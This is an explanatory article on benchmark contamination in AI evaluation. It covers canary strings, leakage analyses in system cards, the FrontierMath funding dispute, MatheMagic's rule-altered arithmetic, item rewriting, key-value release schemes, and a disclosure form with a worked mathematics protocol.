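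Benchmark creators can put the same long random code, called a marker string or canary string, into every file so that developers can filter out any document that contains it. Many creators included BIG-bench's string in their own files, so that a filter for the old string would also remove the new files. This takes almost no effort, but it fails if developers ignore the string or if somebody copies an item without it.

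According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce canary strings. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company uses other filters instead of relying on these strings. A model that reproduces a string must have trained on some document containing it, but that document may have been a blog post about evaluation rather than a test file.

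Some developers also look for leakage after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes three examples, which the online summaries *Section 6* and *SWE-bench* describe. For CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, Anthropic made new variants of the questions. The model scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the variants, and the other models also did slightly better on the variants. This is evidence that the scores did not depend much on memorisation, unless the variants were easier. For MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, a large share of the images were in the training data, through textbooks and homework sites. Anthropic left out the score because equally difficult variants were hard to make.

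For SWE-bench, a language model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would have. If a problem was flagged for any model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score. This is milder than the Anti-Hack score, which counts flagged problems as wrong. Mythos Preview kept its lead at every threshold. But the method is based on copied code and comments, so it could miss cases where a model had memorized what to repair but wrote different code.

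### Private test sets

To test a model on private questions, evaluators need either a copy of the model or a way to send it the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that companies often cannot share a proprietary model, and that sending questions to its developer's servers may expose the questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

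Secrecy also means that fewer people can check the items. The June 2026 change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350. Mathematicians might have found some of these errors sooner if more of them had been able to see the problems.

FrontierMath was supposedly a private test, but there was also a dispute over who could see it. OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% on it, when earlier models had reached only 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and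 many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known the details. Meyer (2025) reported the criticism in Fortune under the title *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in a statement under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders cannot check a verbal promise, and a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model.

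As a safeguard, Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This protects less than full secrecy would, since mathematicians could solve the problems for OpenAI. The set is also small. If a model's true accuracy is 25% on all the problems, the difference between its scores on these 50 and on the other 250 has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so a gap of up to 13 points could be due to chance.

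### New items with known dates

A model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench therefore add recent questions regularly, and MathArena uses new mathematics competitions. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) point out in *MATHEMAGIC* that such tests need constant manual updates. New items also lose their value quickly, because later training corpora are likely to include them.

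*Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USAMO, an American mathematics olympiad, while its predecessor scored 69.3%. It rules out contamination because the exam opened on 21 March 2026, after the model's training data cutoff. This is a good argument against direct contamination if the developer's cutoff date is correct, but a new problem can still follow a pattern common in the training data.

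Both models answered the same exam questions, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the improvement. Comparing scores on problems from different dates is less reliable. Suppose a model scores 60% on the spring problems and its successor scores 68% on the autumn problems. If the older model also scores 68% on the autumn problems, those problems were easier and the successor is no better. Evaluators can only check this if they can still run the older model.

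A drop in scores after the cutoff date does not prove contamination either. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which reformatting the questions alone could create or remove such a drop.

### Arithmetic with new rules

MatheMagic avoids the need for new human-written problems by changing the rules of arithmetic. A program takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and applies one of nine changes. For instance, 123 + 10 becomes 1,230 if "+" now means multiplication, and 138 if every result increases by 5. If numbers are read backwards, the calculation becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is written as 223. A random seed determines the items and the details of each rule, so anyone can recreate a test from its seed or make a new test by changing the seed.

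O'Brien and colleagues generated five sets of 405 questions. Without examples or an explanation of the rule, GPT-5 scored 19.8%, because the ordinary answer happened to be correct for about a fifth of the questions. With eight worked examples it scored 73.3%, and with 512 it scored 87.2%. When the prompt stated the rule, it scored 83.7% without examples and 96.4% with 512. GPT-5's scores on the five sets differed no more than expected by chance, so changing the seed does not seem to change the difficulty much.

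A developer could train on MatheMagic's output, as with any published generator. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on questions from all nine rules. On new questions, accuracy rose by 55.1 points for the rule that reverses the sign of the result, but fell by 21.4 points for the rule that swaps two digits. The gain on the sign rule shows that a published generator, which Angulo and colleagues count among the remedies for distributional contamination, can fail to protect against it when the rule is simple.

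MatheMagic also measures something different from most mathematics tests, since a model can be good at competition problems and still have trouble ignoring the usual meaning of "+". O'Brien and colleagues did not test people. They acknowledge that several rules may fit the same examples, so an answer marked wrong may be reasonable.

### Does rewriting old items work?

Rewriting an existing benchmark is cheaper than writing a new one, and it might preserve what the old one measures. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of doing this on five benchmarks. They used ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and judged each method by two measures:

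fidelity = 1 − share of questions on which a clean model's result changes after rewriting

resistance = 1 − share of rewritten questions on which the result changes after the model trains on the originals

Here, a result is whether the model answered a single question correctly. Both measures count changes in results even when they cancel out in the total score, so if two of ten questions go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the fidelity is only 0.6.

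For mild contamination, the researchers mixed each benchmark with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. These are some of the average results for MMLU:

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
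| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined (MPA) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that require analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small changes to the questions kept fidelity high but hardly improved resistance to contamination. Generating new questions from the old ones improved resistance a great deal, but it changed a clean model's result on about a third of the questions. No method meant to preserve the questions' meaning was significantly more resistant than the unaltered test on every benchmark.

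Fidelity can be low because rewriting a question changed its correct answer. In the study, one rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" specified the United States, which made the recorded answer wrong. But a rewritten question can also be sound and just harder, so low fidelity doesn't prove that a test is bad.

High values on both measures can also mislead. On RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places, translation into Chinese appeared to achieve the balance that the researchers found nowhere else, with a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.966 under mild contamination. But fidelity on RepliQA was above 0.95 for every method, probably because clean models got nearly all the questions wrong in any form. If the contaminated models also failed on the Chinese version, its resistance would be high whether or not the translation was a useful test.

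The models treated as clean may also have been contaminated. Sun and colleagues accepted only models that passed three detectors, but two of these, Min-K% Prob and the test for the published order, can easily miss contamination. This concern does not apply to RepliQA, which was too new for any of the models to have trained on it.

### Releasing questions in a form that resists training

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark without its questions in readable form. When a transformer reads a question, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and the model uses these stored numbers when it writes the answer. For each question, the benchmark's creators would release

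(K and V for all layers, h, Y)

where K and V are the keys and values, h is the last token's internal state just before the final layer, and Y is the correct answer in plain text. A model can continue from these numbers, but ordinary pretraining needs the original tokens.

The proposal works only if the text is too difficult or expensive to recover from the numbers, a model answers about as well from the numbers as it would from the text, and the numbers can be converted for other models. The numbers come from one "anchor" model, and evaluators would convert them for another model with a mathematical mapping between the two models' internal representations. Al-Lawati and colleagues support this with research showing that separately trained networks develop similar representations, but they have not built and tested a complete benchmark.

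Each property is open to doubt. Existing attacks can recover text from keys and values in models with an older form of attention, though they work much less well on many newer designs. Errors in translation could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. The method applies only to transformers and suits single questions better than conversations or multi-step agent tasks. Storage is a smaller problem, since compression can reduce the keys and values for 100,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B from 50 gigabytes to about 350 megabytes.

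Two further objections concern deliberate cheating. If a model can answer a question from the stored numbers, somebody who runs the anchor model may also be able to recover the text by adding the instruction "repeat the question". A developer could also keep the numbers fixed and train a model to produce the published answers from them. The proposal therefore seems more promising against accidental contamination than against deliberate cheating. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not address source documents, later outcomes or familiar patterns.

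### What a report should disclose

Since no remedy covers every type, readers need to know which ones the evaluators used. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields for each published score:

- **Groups:** the scores for different kinds of items, with the number of items and an interval for each.
- **Elicitation budget:** how much effort went into getting the model's best performance, including the testing software and its version, the token or computing limit, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators combined them.
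- **Contamination controls:** an entry of "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" for each of the five types.
- **Regeneration:** whether others can generate new items by the same procedure.

Evaluators who enter "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the developer could check, whether they did not try to check, or whether they know but cannot disclose the answer. The form relies on honesty, and someone can write "controlled" without good evidence.

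Two people who had not helped design the scheme applied it to 41 documents to see what reports already disclose, looking only at the first capability score in the main text of each. The final analysis covered 38 documents: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party reports. Of these, 92% gave at least some information about the elicitation budget, but only 13% stated it fully. Full information was also rare for the other types: 39% gave it for separate groups, 11% for regeneration and 5% for direct contamination. No document addressed all five types.

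None of the system cards gave full information on any field, partly because the study measured only how well documents describe one score. A card with a careful contamination analysis of a later benchmark received no credit for it.

The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

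κ is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The coders' κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. One coder who recoded five documents reached 0.84 with their own earlier codes.

κ can be low even when a category is clear. If two coders independently enter "absent" for 90% of documents, they will agree on 82% by chance, so if they actually agree on 82%, κ is 0. Something similar happened for derivative and distributional contamination, where the coders agreed on 79% of documents and κ was 0.00. For separate groups and acquired contamination, the coders really did disagree, often about whether a category applied at all.

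One of the researchers settled the 98 disputed entries. The share of documents with full results for separate groups could be between 14% and 51%, depending on how those entries are settled. The finding that no document covered all five types is much more reliable, because neither coder gave any document full marks for derivative contamination.

### A protocol for one mathematics benchmark

Evaluators could combine these remedies. For example, they might want to know how far to trust a new model's score on 300 public mathematics problems. After the model's release, they could commission 300 new problems from authors who follow the original instructions. Other mathematicians could then solve a mixture of old and new problems, without knowing which is which, to check the answer keys and the difficulty.

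The evaluators then write an altered version of every problem, old and new, with different numbers and names. They also choose a control benchmark that needs similar skills but has a different format, and an older model that finished training before the public problems appeared. Before testing, they fix the prompt, the token limit and the planned analysis. The results are:

| Test | Older model | New model | New model, altered versions |
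|---|---|---|---|
| 300 public problems | 67% | 84% | 74% |
| 300 new problems | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Control benchmark | 58% | 63% | – |

The older model scores about the same on public and new problems, so the two sets are probably similar in difficulty. The new model scores 12 points higher on the public ones (95% interval about 5 to 19). This gap is an estimate of how much exposure raised its public score.

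The altered versions help explain the difference. Altering the new problems lowers the new model's score by 3 points. The model cannot have trained on these problems, so this fall estimates how much harder the alterations make a problem. Altering the public problems lowers its score by 10 points, and the extra 7 points may come from memory of the original wording or numbers. The other 5 points of the inflation remain in its score on the altered public problems. This division is uncertain, because a paired analysis gives the 7-point estimate an interval of about 0 to 14 if a fifth of the results change in each set.

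The new model gained 17 points over the older one on the public problems, but only 6 on the new problems and 5 on the control. The similar gains on the new problems and the control suggest a modest improvement that is not limited to one format. If the control had stayed at 58%, the gain on the new problems might have come only from practice with this kind of problem.

The evaluators publish this record with the scores:

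| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, each with its number of problems and an interval |
| Elicitation budget | named software and version, one attempt per problem, 64,000 tokens, no tools |
| Direct contamination | public problems: unknown, because the training data are secret; new problems: controlled, because the authors wrote them after the model's release |
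| Derivative contamination | unknown, because nobody checked whether the authors adapted published problems |
| Temporal contamination | not applicable, because no later event determines the answers |
| Distributional contamination | controlled by comparing original and altered versions; whether the model trained on similar problems is unknown |
| Acquired contamination | not applicable, because the model had no access to tools, files or a network |
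| Regeneration | instructions for authors are public; new problems appear after one year |

The scores suggest exposure to the public problems but do not show which ones were in the training data, so the entry for those problems remains "unknown". The entry for the new problems is valid only for this model. If the evaluators tested it through the developer's servers, the developer now has the questions. The evaluators will then need another set for the developer's next model, or they will have to enter "unknown" for that model too.
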